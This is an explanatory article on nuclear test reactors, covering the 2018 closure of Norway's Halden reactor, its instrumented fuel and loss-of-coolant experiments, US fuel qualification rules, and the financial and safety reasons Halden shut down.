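# The loss of nuclear test reactors: Halden's closure, the unfunded Versatile Test Reactor, and the evidence applicants can produce

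## What does a test reactor do, and why does a licence applicant need one?

A test reactor is a nuclear reactor used to expose fuels and materials to neutrons under controlled conditions, not to sell power. Engineers put a sample in or near the core, leave it there for anything from seconds to years, and measure how the neutrons changed it. Companies that want to sell a new fuel or build a new kind of reactor submit those measurements to a safety regulator as evidence.

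Few test reactors exist, and most are old. Norway closed its Halden reactor in 2018, after some sixty years of fuel testing. The United States has had no fast-neutron test reactor since the early 1990s, and Congress gave the planned one, the Versatile Test Reactor, no money for fiscal year 2022. Losing such reactors deprives researchers of knowledge about how solids behave after long exposure to neutrons, which nobody can yet calculate reliably from theory alone.

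### What neutrons do to fuel and metal

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons with an average energy of about 2 million electronvolts. Neutrons that stay near that energy are called fast neutrons. Most power reactors contain a moderator, usually water, which slows the neutrons through repeated collisions until their energy is a small fraction of one electronvolt. These are called thermal neutrons, and they split uranium-235 far more readily than fast neutrons do.

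Neutron flux is the number of neutrons that cross a square centimetre each second. The thermal flux in Halden's experiments was 1 to 5 × 10¹³, which is fairly low for a test reactor, according to *Post-Halden Reactor Irradiation Testing for ATF* (Jensen, Wachs and colleagues, 2018), an Idaho National Laboratory study of the gaps that Halden left. ATF, or accident-tolerant fuel, is new fuel and cladding meant to withstand loss of cooling for longer in existing water-cooled reactors. The High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has the highest fast flux of any US irradiation reactor, about 10¹⁵ at its peak. The flux is about half that in a position big enough to be useful, according to the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee's *Assessment of Missions and Requirements for a New U.S. Test Reactor* (2016), a draft by outside advisers to the Department of Energy.

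Fuel for a water-cooled reactor is a stack of ceramic uranium dioxide pellets inside a thin metal tube, the cladding. Each fission splits one atom into two, and some of the new atoms are xenon and krypton, gases that do not dissolve in the solid. The gas gathers in bubbles, which make the pellet swell, and some of the gas escapes and raises the pressure inside the tube. The centre of a pellet is hundreds of degrees hotter than its rim, so the pellet cracks. As fission products build up, the pellet conducts heat less well and its centre gets hotter still. In time the swollen pellet presses on the cladding. Heavily used fuel can also crumble in a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which a reactor loses cooling water and its fuel overheats. The tube can balloon and burst, and the fuel fragments may then slide down inside it and spill out through the opening.

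Fast neutrons do most of the damage in metal by knocking atoms out of their places. Many of the atoms drop back into vacant sites. The defects that remain harden the metal and make it brittle, and the vacant sites can cluster into voids that make a steel part swell. Under steady load the metal also creeps, deforming slowly at stresses it would otherwise bear. Engineers measure this damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times radiation has knocked each atom out of its place. HFIR delivers about 6 dpa a year, and developers of structural materials for advanced reactors typically want results from doses above 100 dpa.

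No computer model is yet good enough to replace the test, at least for metals. *Capability Needs for Irradiated and Radioactive Materials Research* (Edsinger, Cummings and colleagues, 2022) draws on an industry review that treats stress corrosion cracking as the main threat to the integrity of today's water-cooled reactors, because nobody can predict how it will behave. The paper also notes that some steel in boiling-water reactors embrittles at a higher rate where the neutron flux is lower, and that the industry wants data on why. If the rate of exposure matters as well as the total, a test that delivers decades' worth of neutrons in a few years may give the wrong answer.

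Burnup, the usual measure of a fuel's exposure, is the energy the fuel has released per unit mass of its original uranium or other heavy metal. Fuel in a large water-cooled reactor produces roughly 40 megawatts per tonne of uranium, so 1,250 days at full power give 50,000 megawatt-days per tonne, or 50 gigawatt-days, which is typical of spent fuel today. Fast-reactor designers more often quote the percentage of heavy atoms that have split, and one per cent is a little over 9 gigawatt-days per tonne. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists on its *Fuel Qualification* page a report on one metallic fuel that covers burnup up to 10 per cent, nearly twice the typical figure for spent water-reactor fuel. Fuel in ordinary service takes years to reach either level.

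### One irradiation test from start to finish

A developer of new cladding for water-cooled reactors begins by writing down the conditions that the fuel must survive: temperatures, pressures, power levels, total exposure, and the accidents that the safety analysis assumes. Its engineers must then make samples the way the factory will make the product, because small differences in manufacturing matter. *Fuel Qualification for Advanced Reactors* (NUREG-2246), the NRC's March 2022 guidance, gives the example of zirconium cladding, whose heat treatment changes the point at which it fails in a sudden power surge.

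Next they choose how to hold the sample in the core. *Advanced test reactor testing experience* describes three arrangements at the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR), a water-cooled thermal reactor from the 1960s at Idaho National Laboratory. The simplest is a sealed capsule that sits in the reactor's coolant. An instrumented capsule adds lines running out of the core, through which operators adjust conditions during the test. The most elaborate is a test loop, a tube through the reactor with its own coolant, pressure, temperature and chemistry, set to imitate a power reactor. Corrosion of a new cladding is tested in the loop because the ATR's coolant stays below 100 °C, whereas water in a commercial pressurised reactor is at about 300 °C. Idaho tested accident-tolerant fuel in dry capsules in a series called ATF-1 and in a water loop in ATF-2.

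The sample then stays in the core for months or years. A simple capsule provides little data until it comes out, whereas Halden specialised in measuring fuel rods while the reactor ran. After removal, the sample sits under water while its short-lived radioactivity dies down. A shielded cask then carries it to a hot cell, a thick-walled room where technicians handle it with remote manipulators. For the post-irradiation examination, they photograph and measure the rod, scan it for fission products, puncture it to collect the gas, and finally cut it up for microscopes and strength tests. *Standardization of Subsized Specimens for Post-Irradiation Examination*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), notes that this work is also slow. The buildings it needs are wearing out, and the first entry in the Edsinger committee's list of gaps in US capability was the refurbishment or replacement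 of hot cells in Idaho.

Some samples go back for a second test. In refabrication, technicians cut a used rod into test lengths, reseal them and fit instruments, so that the aged fuel can undergo a simulated accident in another reactor. Rods from commercial power stations can be refabricated without first spending years in a test reactor.

The numbers then go into what the NRC calls an evaluation model, which may be a large computer code or just a formula fitted to data. The developer describes the model and the evidence in a topical report, a document on one safety subject that NRC staff review once and later applicants can cite. TRISO fuel, poppy-seed-sized uranium particles with protective coatings, is an example. The Department of Energy put its first modern batch into the ATR in late 2006 and kept it there for about three years. The Electric Power Research Institute turned the results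 of that test and a second one into a topical report, which the NRC approved in 2020 with conditions and limitations. The NRC's *Development, Qualification, and Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Fuel Concepts* (2026) describes how Kairos Power, a reactor developer, built its own reports partly on that approval and cited them in its application for the Hermes reactor. The NRC issued a construction permit for Hermes in 2023, about seventeen years after the first test began. This is only one case, and the government programme was unhurried, but two years would be an unrealistic expectation for any applicant.

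### What each kind of facility can show

The ATR, HFIR and Halden are steady-state test reactors. They hold samples under controlled conditions for long periods to show how fuel and metal age. With extra equipment, some of them can also raise and lower the power of a single rod to imitate a power station that adjusts its output to demand.

A transient test reactor, by contrast, such as the Transient Reactor Test Facility (TREAT) in Idaho, puts a sample through a short burst of power to find out when and how it fails. TREAT restarted in 2017 after more than twenty years on standby. It cannot age fuel, so all but fresh samples must come from rods that have already spent years in other reactors. Transient tests can be done quickly. Jensen and colleagues recall that an earlier American programme, SPERT, ran hundreds of them in less than three years. Regulators used those experiments to set their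 first limits for water-reactor fuel in sudden power surges.

A zero-power critical assembly sustains a chain reaction at so low a power that the fuel barely warms. Physicists use it to check how much fuel a given arrangement needs and how strongly a control rod acts. It provides no data on swelling or embrittlement, but a licence application also needs its results, and these too are incomplete. Many new designs use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, and the NRC reported in July 2026 that no critical experiments with irradiated fuel exist for that range.

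Power reactor owners sometimes agree to load a few lead test rods or assemblies, which are small quantities of a new fuel used to collect operating data before wider use. This exposes the fuel to more realistic conditions than any test loop can provide. But the owner is selling electricity and doesn't want a leaking rod, so the new fuel traditionally goes where conditions are mildest and isn't tested to failure. Jensen and colleagues still regard these rods as essential after Halden's closure, chiefly as a supply of aged fuel for ramp and accident tests in other reactors.

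### What the applicant must prove

In the United States, the applicant for a licence or approval must supply the evidence. The central rule is section 50.43(e) of the federal nuclear regulations, which applies to designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, or that rely on passive or other innovative means for safety. According to the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations, the NRC approves such a design only if the applicant has demonstrated each safety feature through "analysis, appropriate test programs, experience, or a combination thereof". The applicant must also show that the features work acceptably together, and must have enough data to check its analytical tools across normal operation, transients and specified accidents. Part 53, a newer set of rules for advanced reactors, contains a similar duty and explicitly mentions prototype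 testing, according to the eCFR's *Design requirements* page.

Section 50.43(e) does not mention test reactors, and an applicant could in principle rely on analysis. The requirement for data mostly rules this out, because an analysis of irradiated fuel is only as reliable as the data from irradiated fuel it has been checked against. However, the requirement does not apply to a construction permit, so a company can start building with a plan for getting its data later. It can also propose a prototype plant and do the testing there, under extra conditions that protect the public. As of March 2022, the NRC had never licensed a reactor that way.

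NUREG-2246 describes what the NRC considers good data. This guidance is not legally binding, but the NRC said in 2026 that applicants had used it successfully for both established and advanced fuels. NUREG-2246 defines fuel qualification as the process of planning, testing and analysis that gives reasonable assurance that a fuel, made to its specification, will behave as described in the safety analysis. Experimental data take up the largest part of the review.

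Covering the operating range is the most demanding part. The tests should span every condition that the fuel will meet, so the NRC looks for long steady irradiation in a realistic environment, tests at high power and with reduced cooling, power ramps, and simulated accidents. An applicant has to justify any region where data are missing or sparse. Sometimes that is easy. For example, fuel at low burnup may need no examination if the effects that limit its life appear only at higher burnup. The applicant should not use its model outside the tested range unless it has a physical argument for the extrapolation.

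The staff would also like applicants to hold back some of the data when fitting a model and use it to check the result. A formula fitted to twenty measurements will match those twenty, but that is little evidence that it works under conditions nobody measured. The staff concede that irradiated samples are scarce, and that they have previously accepted limits derived from a single data set with nothing held back.

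The remaining requests concern the test itself. The samples should match the manufacturing specification. The laboratory should work under a recognised quality-assurance programme and state its measurement errors. An applicant who relies on old records must show that the records meet the same standard or justify using them. The applicant also needs to explain how the test differs from real service, because test reactors are generally too small for full-size fuel.

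Researchers have developed methods that use very small samples to build up burnup several times faster than normal. The NRC welcomes these methods as a way to understand a fuel. In 2022, though, its staff had found no account of how the altered samples and conditions bias the results, and they wanted more justification before such tests could replace full-scale ones. Their caution seems right, given what evidence from boiling-water reactors suggests about exposure rates. An applicant with little data may still apply, using pessimistic assumptions to cover the gap, but the staff offer no general rule for how pessimistic those assumptions must be.

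### How many test reactors are left

According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA project focuses on research reactor testing of fuels and materials*, the IAEA counted 228 operating research reactors in 2026. Of these, 65 did some fuel or materials testing, with at least 14 more planned or under construction. An older consultancy report, ANT International's *Material Test Reactors and other Irradiation Facilities*, took a figure of 83 test reactors from the IAEA's database. The two counts may define test reactors differently, so the difference is weak evidence of a decline.

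The closures are better evidence. France shut its OSIRIS reactor in 2015, after 49 years. Canada's NRU shut down in March 2018 after 60 years, and Halden closed within months of it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), which runs joint research for countries with nuclear industries, described the supply of test facilities as in significant decline, and it repeated the warning in 2022 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022). According to the IAEA, most of the world's research reactors have run for more than 50 years. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee found that each of the five main US candidates for irradiation testing was about that old or older.

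The total of sixty-five includes reactors that can do only modest work. An applicant needs one that has the right flux and coolant, can run the required type of test, and has a free test position. For example, when Halden closed, Jensen and colleagues knew of no other facility in the western world that could run loss-of-coolant tests on fuel inside a reactor.

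## What could the Halden reactor measure that others could not?

The loss-of-coolant rig was one of about thirty experiments that the Halden reactor could hold at once. The Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), a Norwegian research foundation, started the reactor in the late 1950s as a demonstration plant for a national nuclear power industry. Norway never built that industry, as Holcombe, Haugen and colleagues write in *Nuclear Fuel and Materials Research, Experimental Capabilities*, and IFE tested fuel for other countries' power stations instead.

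### Hot water and a modest flux

Halden produced at most 25 megawatts of heat, less than a hundredth of the output of a large power reactor. Heavy water, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water, was both the moderator and the coolant. It circulated through the core without pumps. The core had about 110 usable positions, according to *Capabilities of the Halden Reactor and ATR Modifications* (DeHart, 2021). Typically, 65 to 75 held the fuel that kept the chain reaction going, and 15 to 35 held test rigs. Operators left the rest empty to reduce radiation damage to the pressure vessel.

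Halden's coolant was at about 240 °C, whereas most research reactors stay below 100 °C. A test rod in it was therefore fairly close to power-station temperatures, and engineers needed less equipment to reach them. Where the water had to match exactly, they used one of the ten or eleven test loops in the core. A loop for boiling-water reactor conditions ran at 288 °C and 72 bar, and one for pressurised-water reactor conditions ran at 290 to 340 °C and 150 to 160 bar. Others reproduced conditions in the Canadian CANDU or Russian VVER designs. Chemists could dose each loop separately, for instance with boric acid and lithium hydroxide for pressurised water.

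The ATR in Idaho had only one loop for civilian work in 2018, and all of the thirty or so short rods inside shared the same water. Jensen and colleagues explain that steam in that loop would have raised the reactor's power, so boiling-water conditions were almost impossible there. Halden could boil the water. It could also keep a loop running after a rod had leaked, because some loops had oversized clean-up systems. Developers who want to know where a fuel fails need a facility that can handle failed rods, and IFE reserved one loop at Halden for studying how such rods deteriorate.

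Halden's thermal flux was modest, which was an advantage for much of this work. The flux in the Idaho loop was several times higher, and Jensen and colleagues consider it too high for many applications. Halden's flux was in the same range as a power reactor's, and its test rods produced around 15 kilowatts per metre, against about 20 in a typical pressurised-water reactor. The disadvantage was that fuel aged no faster in Halden than in a power station, and a developer who wanted a high radiation dose in steel had to go elsewhere.

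### Measuring a rod while the reactor runs

Examining a rod in a hot cell after the test can show how much gas it released in total, but not when the gas came out or how hot the pellet was at the time. Halden's staff measured both during the test. Such measurements are difficult because radiation ruins most electronics, the space is a few centimetres wide, and every cable must leave through a pressure-tight wall.

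Their main sensor was the linear variable differential transformer (LVDT), a position gauge made of little more than wire and steel. Three coils sit in a row around a small sliding magnetic core. An alternating current in the middle coil induces a voltage in each outer coil. The outer coils are wired in opposition, so their voltages cancel when the core is in the centre. When the core moves, one voltage grows and the other shrinks, and the difference between them gives the distance it has moved.

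Halden's engineers could therefore measure anything that could be made to move the LVDT's core. To measure gas pressure, they attached the core to a small bellows that was squeezed by the gas inside the fuel rod. To measure swelling, they connected the core to the stack of pellets, and to measure growth of the cladding, they connected it to the end of the tube. They could also measure temperature by running a metal rod down the middle of the fuel and using an LVDT to measure how much the metal rod lengthened.

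Halden's staff measured the temperature at one point with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals whose voltage depends on temperature, placed in a hole at the centre of the pellets. The tungsten-alloy thermocouples worked up to about 1,800 °C. Neutrons slowly turn some of the tungsten into other elements, which shifts the reading, so the staff corrected for the drift using separate studies of the alloy. A diameter gauge applied the coil principle to two feelers that touched opposite sides of the rod. A hydraulic drive moved the gauge along the rod to find where the cladding had crept inwards, bulged, or gathered oxide and deposits. Nearby neutron detectors gave the rod's power.

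Together these readings show how one change in the rod leads to another. For example, if the pressure starts to climb when the centre of the fuel passes a certain temperature, a modeller learns when gas begins to escape. The modeller can also check a computer code against the whole history of the rod instead of only its final state.

Technicians at Halden used similar methods on steel. To study stress corrosion cracking, they welded electrodes to a notched sample, loaded it with a gas-driven bellows, and tracked the crack's growth by measuring the change in electrical potential across it. IFE slides reproduced by Jensen and colleagues compare creep in two stainless steels, and the grade called 316LN deformed more slowly than ordinary 316. An operator choosing a steel for core components could use that result directly.

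None of these sensors was unique to Halden. The LVDT is a common commercial product that other test reactors have long used. But Jensen and colleagues found no other programme as mature, and they say American laboratories mainly lack experience in fitting instruments into fuel rods, rigs and particular reactors. Halden's staff could also take a rig out between runs, inspect it in a dry shielded compartment beside the reactor, and recalibrate or replace a faulty sensor, repairs that long experiments often depend on.

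### Putting instruments into used fuel

A sensor fitted when the fuel is new may fail long before the fuel reaches high burnup. Halden avoided this problem by refabricating rods that had already spent years in commercial power stations and fitting them with new sensors. This also saved time, because Halden's own reactor aged fuel slowly. The Risø laboratory in Denmark had developed the technique and passed it to Halden in the early 1990s.

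Technicians at IFE's hot cells in Kjeller, near Oslo, began with a neutron radiograph, an image similar to an X-ray, to choose a section of the rod. They cut it to length, drilled the fuel out of both ends and removed the oxide so that the metal would weld. Drilling a hole down the centre was the hard step, because pellets from a used rod are cracked and a drill would scatter the pieces. The technicians filled the rod with liquid carbon dioxide and froze it with liquid nitrogen to hold the fragments in place while they drilled. They lined the hole with a molybdenum tube, let the rod warm slowly, and drew off the remaining gas in a vacuum at 300 °C. Then they inserted the thermocouple, welded on a new end plug, refilled the rod with inert gas, and checked it for leaks.

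By 2018 IFE had fitted instruments to more than 130 used rods in this way. A drawback is that opening a rod releases the gas that built up during its years of service. The technicians then have to choose a replacement gas and a pressure, and these choices can affect the next test.

Many of the rods then went through a power ramp. A coil of tubing around the test rod contained helium-3, a rare form of helium that absorbs neutrons strongly. At high gas pressure, the coil shielded the rod and kept its power low. When operators reduced the pressure, more neutrons reached the rod and its power rose, while the rest of the reactor ran steadily. As the power rises, the pellets expand against the cladding and may crack it. Power companies used such tests to set rules for how gently to raise the power. Sweden's R2 reactor had used the same method, but after Halden's closure Jensen and colleagues found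 no facility still able to run this kind of test. The operators of one facility in Belgium expected to restore its equipment soon.

### The loss-of-coolant tests

The IFA-650 series used a loop, refabricated fuel and online instruments together. Safety limits for a LOCA rested mainly on experiments from the 1970s and 1980s with lightly used fuel, as Jernkvist (2017) explains in *Computational assessment of LOCA simulation tests on high burnup fuel rods*, a study for Sweden's nuclear regulator. Since then, vendors had changed the cladding and power companies had begun keeping fuel in their reactors longer, so regulators needed to know whether the limits still held.

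Halden made its first trial runs in May 2003 with a fresh rod, according to the OECD NEA's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects*. Between 2005 and 2017 it ran 13 tests on fuel from commercial reactors, with burnups of 44 to 92 gigawatt-days per tonne and peak cladding temperatures of 800 to 1,200 °C. These figures come from *Interpretation of Research on Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, and Dispersal at High Burnup* (Bales, Chung and colleagues, 2021), a review by the NRC's research staff.

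In the tests that Jernkvist describes, the sample was one piece of fuel rod, 36 to 48 centimetres long, inside an electrically heated sleeve and a pressure flask. The sleeve replaced the hot neighbouring rods of a real fuel assembly. Operators ran the rod at about 8.5 kilowatts per metre for seven or eight hours. They then cut its power to about 1 to 3 kilowatts per metre, to imitate the heat from radioactive decay after a reactor shuts down, and isolated the flask from its loop. When they opened valves to an empty tank, the pressure fell from about 70 bar to 2 or 3 bar in roughly 30 to 75 seconds, and the water flashed to steam.

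The cladding now heated by 2 to 6 °C a second. Near 800 °C the metal is soft enough for the gas inside to blow it into a balloon, and the balloon usually bursts. In most tests the operators sprayed in a little water to supply the steam that oxidises hot cladding in a real accident. They finished by shutting down the reactor and letting the rod cool slowly, because a rush of cold water might have disturbed the fuel fragments. A scan of the gamma rays from the rod then showed where the fuel had gone.

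Jernkvist modelled four of the Halden tests in detail:

| Test | Burnup (gigawatt-days per tonne) | Origin of the fuel | Peak cladding temperature | Time from start of pressure drop to burst | Movement of fuel along the rod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFA-650.4 | 92 | Pressurised-water reactor, Switzerland | 802 °C | 336 seconds | Large |
| IFA-650.9 | 90 | Pressurised-water reactor, Switzerland | 1,202 °C | 133 seconds | Large |
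| IFA-650.10 | 61 | Pressurised-water reactor, France | 841 °C | 249 seconds | Not significant |
| IFA-650.14 | 71 | Boiling-water reactor, Switzerland | 792 °C | No burst | Significant |

The IFA-650.4 test, in 2006, used fuel that had been through seven operating cycles, far more than usual. Some of the fuel crumbled to powder, slid down into the ballooned section of the rod and spilled out through the burst. Researchers had seen small losses before, but few had tried to measure the effect. In tests at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, a rod lost about one pellet's worth of fuel. According to Bales and colleagues, the Halden result was so significant that LOCA researchers in many countries redirected their work towards it.

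Uranium dioxide fuel with a burnup above about 60 gigawatt-days per tonne can break into pieces smaller than 0.2 millimetres when it heats up suddenly. The leading explanation is that fission gas trapped in tiny bubbles and pores expands and cracks the material around it, though Jernkvist describes the mechanism as poorly understood. Small pieces slip down a swollen tube more easily than the large fragments in the older tests.

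In IFA-650.14 the experimenters left very little gas space in the rod, so that the pressure would fall as the tube swelled and they could stop the test before the tube burst. The fuel moved anyway, so relocation doesn't need a burst. Jernkvist's simulations suggest that it happens while the tube is still swelling.

Used fuel keeps producing heat after it moves. In IFA-650.9, the cladding temperature rose where fragments had collected in the balloon. Jernkvist simulated each test with and without fuel movement and found that the movement added 25 to 250 °C to the calculated peak cladding temperature in the Halden tests. The Studsvik laboratory in Sweden ran similar tests in a furnace, where the heat came from outside the rod, so moving the fuel could not move the heat source. This is the best evidence in the series that a test inside a reactor can reveal something a hot cell cannot.

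Halden had less of an advantage in studying the crumbling itself. Bales and colleagues cite an analysis concluding that nuclear and furnace heating should produce similar temperature patterns across a pellet. Fuel also broke into fine fragments in the furnaces at Studsvik and Oak Ridge. Halden's rods also differed from those in a power station. They were about a tenth of the normal length and had no neighbours to restrain the balloon, and most had a large gas space that kept the pressure high until the cladding burst. Jernkvist expects balloons to grow more slowly in full-length rods, which would make the Halden results pessimistic on that point. But he also expects several balloons in one rod, at places that are hard to predict.

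### How regulators used the results

In 2012, NRC staff reviewed more than 90 LOCA tests from eight programmes and concluded that they could not rule out fuel crumbling and escaping in an accident. In 2015 they advised that no immediate action was necessary, largely because of existing limits on fuel use. The issue came up again when American companies asked to exceed the burnup limit of about 62 gigawatt-days per tonne.

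Bales and colleagues responded in 2021 with thresholds that other NRC staff could use when reviewing applications. They combined results from more than 35 tests at Halden, Studsvik and Oak Ridge. At Halden, experimenters had shaken the fragments out of four of the rods and measured the fragments' sizes. The review concluded that fine fragmentation begins at about 55 gigawatt-days per tonne, below the existing limit, and that fuel moves along the rod only where the cladding has stretched by more than 3 per cent. Where fuel exceeds both thresholds, Bales and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that all of it could escape. The review is the research staff's interpretation and does not bind applicants.

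The thresholds are uncertain. The stretching threshold comes from Studsvik's furnace tests, where the average was 3.7 per cent with a wide spread. Nobody had measured fragment sizes between 45 and 60 gigawatt-days per tonne, so the burnup threshold of 55 is an extrapolation from higher burnups. Burnup may also be too simple a guide. A rule based on burnup and temperature considerably overestimated the crumbling in two of the five tests that Jernkvist modelled, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has since reported that the fuel's power before the accident may matter too. Because they had so few data, the NRC's researchers chose cautious thresholds, and an applicant who wants looser ones will need more tests.

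In its foreword to Jernkvist's study, the Swedish regulator warns that calculations that leave out fuel movement can seriously underestimate cladding temperature and oxidation in a damaged rod. A vendor's code could therefore match the experiments of the 1970s and still give wrong results for heavily used fuel.

### A laboratory with a hundred owners

IFE owned the reactor, but much of the research was part of the Halden Reactor Project, a joint programme that began in 1958 under what is now the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. For 2018 to 2020 it had 20 member countries and, by Holcombe and colleagues' count, more than 100 participating organisations, including regulators, power companies, fuel vendors and research institutes. Members committed money and staff for three years at a time. A board of representatives from the member countries set priorities, a technical committee helped plan the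 experiments, and IFE carried them out. Companies that wanted private results could pay for separate tests, and the reactor's finances partly depended on this income.

This arrangement let competitors and their regulators learn from the same experiment. Early slides on the IFA-650 tests in the NRC's files list the NRC alongside the French power company EDF and the fuel vendor Framatome. Vendors could influence the programme without revealing their trade secrets. Jensen and colleagues say that regulators considered the work independent enough to reduce the number of confirmatory tests they needed before approving a new product. Jensen and colleagues also argue that the project's structure and staff would be a greater loss than the hardware. Although they worked with Halden, their judgement is plausible, because another laboratory can buy a loop but would need decades to build up results that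 both sides of a licensing review trust.

The Halden project shared its data but did not automatically make them public. Jernkvist thanks the project for permission to publish results from the four tests he studied. Some of the IFA-650 data also went to an IAEA exercise in which 27 organisations worked on their accident codes and could compare their models. One experiment could therefore improve safety calculations in many countries, including some that could never have afforded a test reactor.

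The project had a second branch, which studied how operators monitor and control a plant and how human error arises. This work did not need the reactor, and IFE planned to continue it unchanged after the shutdown.

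## Why did Halden close?

IFE's board voted on 27 June 2018 to close the reactor permanently, though the employees' representatives voted against. IFE (2018) announced that it would not apply for a new operating licence when the current one expired in 2020, and that it would not restart the reactor before then. The reactor was already idle because a safety valve had failed. The board's main reason was financial, because running the reactor after 2020 would have meant business risks that IFE could not carry alone.

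The government's part in the decision to close Halden was indirect, although Bellona (2018), a Norwegian environmental group, credited it with the decision. The government gave IFE extra money in 2018 and was helping to pay for waste management and decommissioning, but IFE could not count on it to support further operation.

### The iodine release and the failed valve

In October 2016, radioactive iodine escaped from damaged fuel at Halden. According to an Idaho National Laboratory slide deck, the safety valve caused the release, but Norwegian sources give a different cause.

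IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, gives the sequence in its *Information note on iodine releases associated with the October 2016 incident* (2017). IFE had stopped the reactor for maintenance on 8 October. On 17 October staff took a test assembly out of the reactor and put it in a handling compartment in the same building. Three days later they detected radioactive gas there and found that several fuel rods were damaged. On 24 October, while they were moving the damaged rods into separate storage, iodine spread through the reactor hall and everyone left. In *Hendingar i 2016* (2017), the regulator, Statens strålevern, attributes the release to a technical failure during the handling of damaged fuel and does not mention a safety valve. The valve fault came to light in March 2018, during a routine maintenance inspection, according to IFE's annual report. Holcombe and colleagues, who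 worked at IFE, also list the release and the valve fault as separate problems.

The confusion may come from a different set of valves. On 25 October IFE shut off the building's ventilation to limit the release. Bøhmer (2017), then Bellona's general director, writes that this closed valves in the reactor's cooling circuit and stopped the water circulating. IFE first told the regulator that nothing was abnormal. On 1 November, a few hours after the regulator demanded written documentation, IFE reported "a very special condition". Temperature swings in the reactor vessel suggested that the neutron flux was rising, and hydrogen might form. IFE had to ask permission to reopen the valves, even though this would release more radioactivity.

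The release was small. IRSN puts it at about 5 per cent of the annual limit for iodine-131, and the regulator expected no effect on health or the environment. But IFE handled it poorly, taking about 20 hours to notify the regulator, which had been supervising IFE since 2014 because of its weak safety culture. According to Bøhmer, the regulator then withdrew IFE's permission to operate until it had dealt with several problems, and in April 2017 the reactor was still waiting to resume experiments. IFE also asked the IAEA for a safety review. By IFE's (2018) own account, the visiting experts concluded that it strongly emphasised safety, and they proposed some improvements.

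### Fixed costs and unreliable income

Halden's financial trouble began before either fault. *Utredning av den nærings- og forskningsmessige betydningen av IFEs nukleære virksomhet* (Heen, Bremnes and Hervik, 2013), a report for the Research Council of Norway, examined Halden's accounts when IFE was applying for an earlier licence. Members of the joint programme paid fairly steady fees, while income from private contracts varied from year to year. Halden's wage bill rose with Norwegian wages, but the fees did not keep up, so IFE needed more and more private work just to pay its permanent staff.

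A few good years partly hid the problem. Then Japanese customers ordered less after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and by late 2013 IFE was on course to lose 30 to 40 million kroner at Halden that year. Heen and colleagues found that the reactor almost covered its costs when it was full but lost money quickly when it was not, because it needed a minimum crew however few experiments were running. They calculated that IFE could lose about 10 million kroner a year before closure became cheaper, because closing would bring forward the large cost of dismantling. On those figures, closure already made commercial sense in 2013 unless contracts recovered quickly.

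IFE lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations in the seven years before it decided to close Halden, and it blamed mainly the market for Halden's services. The losses averaged about €2.6 million a year, at an institute with an annual turnover of roughly a billion kroner. IFE is a self-owning foundation, with no shareholders or parent company to put in more capital, so it had to cover the losses from reserves it also needed for dismantling the reactor. Heen and colleagues point out that every krone lost would therefore add a krone to the state's eventual clean-up bill. Norwegian taxpayers were in effect covering the reactor's losses, on top of the 45 million kroner a year that the state was paying for Norway's membership of the joint programme.

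The board expected the reactor's finances to get worse. NewsInEnglish.no reported that its chairman, Olav Fjell, told the broadcaster NRK that the reactor would become more demanding and more expensive to operate, while income was unlikely to rise much. Holcombe and colleagues add that regulatory problems had restricted some fuel and materials experiments, and that IFE still had to dispose of old waste. Bellona wrote that the reactor would need another $18 million in revenue in 2019 to stay solvent. That figure calls for caution because it is several times the average past loss and does not appear in IFE's announcement. Even without it, a board that saw no viable future after 2020 had little reason to repair a valve for two more years of losses. The valve probably affected the date of the closure more than the decision to close.

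### Why the users did not pay more

The users Heen and colleagues surveyed valued the reactor and cared whether it closed, and much of the planned research could not easily move elsewhere. The past losses were also small when divided among the 20 member countries that benefited, at about €130,000 each per year.

The way Halden charged for its work probably explains much of this. Private customers paid only when they wanted a test, so in other years they contributed nothing towards keeping the reactor available, even though they might want a place in the core the following year. Members of the joint programme paid every year, but they shared the results, so a country that paid extra would have subsidised the others. Their fees also supported human-factors research, which did not need the reactor and made up about 40 per cent of the work, according to IFE figures in Radwaste Solutions' *Norway's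 Halden reactor takes first step toward decommissioning* (2025). Heen and colleagues suggested moving more of the joint programme to fuels and materials if private contracts stayed scarce, provided that members did not leave as a result.

Norway paid the costs that foreign income didn't cover, so members had little reason to offer more until closure was near. By then, keeping the reactor open would have meant taking on the risks of relicensing and repairing an old reactor in another country. Many users also expected a replacement. In 2013, Heen and colleagues thought France's Jules Horowitz reactor could take over some of Halden's work within five to ten years, and doubted there would be demand for both. The French reactor was still unfinished when Halden closed.

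Some customers may also not have thought the tests were worth a higher price. The fall in private contracts is some evidence for this, though Japanese power companies whose reactors were shut down after Fukushima had less need for fuel tests at any price.

Norway, with no nuclear power stations, got rather little from the reactor, yet it paid about 30 per cent of the joint programme's cost, according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*. The companies that grew out of Halden all came from the human-factors work. Heen and colleagues considered the plans of one thorium-fuel company, Thor Energy, the strongest Norwegian business argument for keeping the reactor.

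### Obsolete, or a strategic asset?

Bellona had campaigned against Halden for about thirty years. In 2018 it described the reactor as obsolete and expensive, with fewer and fewer paying customers. Halden had produced about 10 of Norway's 17 tonnes of spent fuel. The government projected that dismantling the country's reactors and storing their waste would cost about $1.5 billion, of which IFE had funded only a fraction.

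Bellona also argued that the 2016 incident could have been much more serious, claiming that the iodine release had caused hydrogen to build up in the core, as at Fukushima. Bøhmer's article of the previous year mentions only a danger that hydrogen would form, which it attributes to the closed valves, so the later claim is an exaggeration. The operator still deserves criticism for losing cooling circulation and at first reporting nothing abnormal.

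Norway would have had to pay most of the clean-up bill even if Halden had stayed open, which weakens the bill as an argument for closure. Heen and colleagues understood that ten more years of operation would hardly change the cost of storing the waste. They assumed that the reactor's safety was satisfactory and did not assess it.

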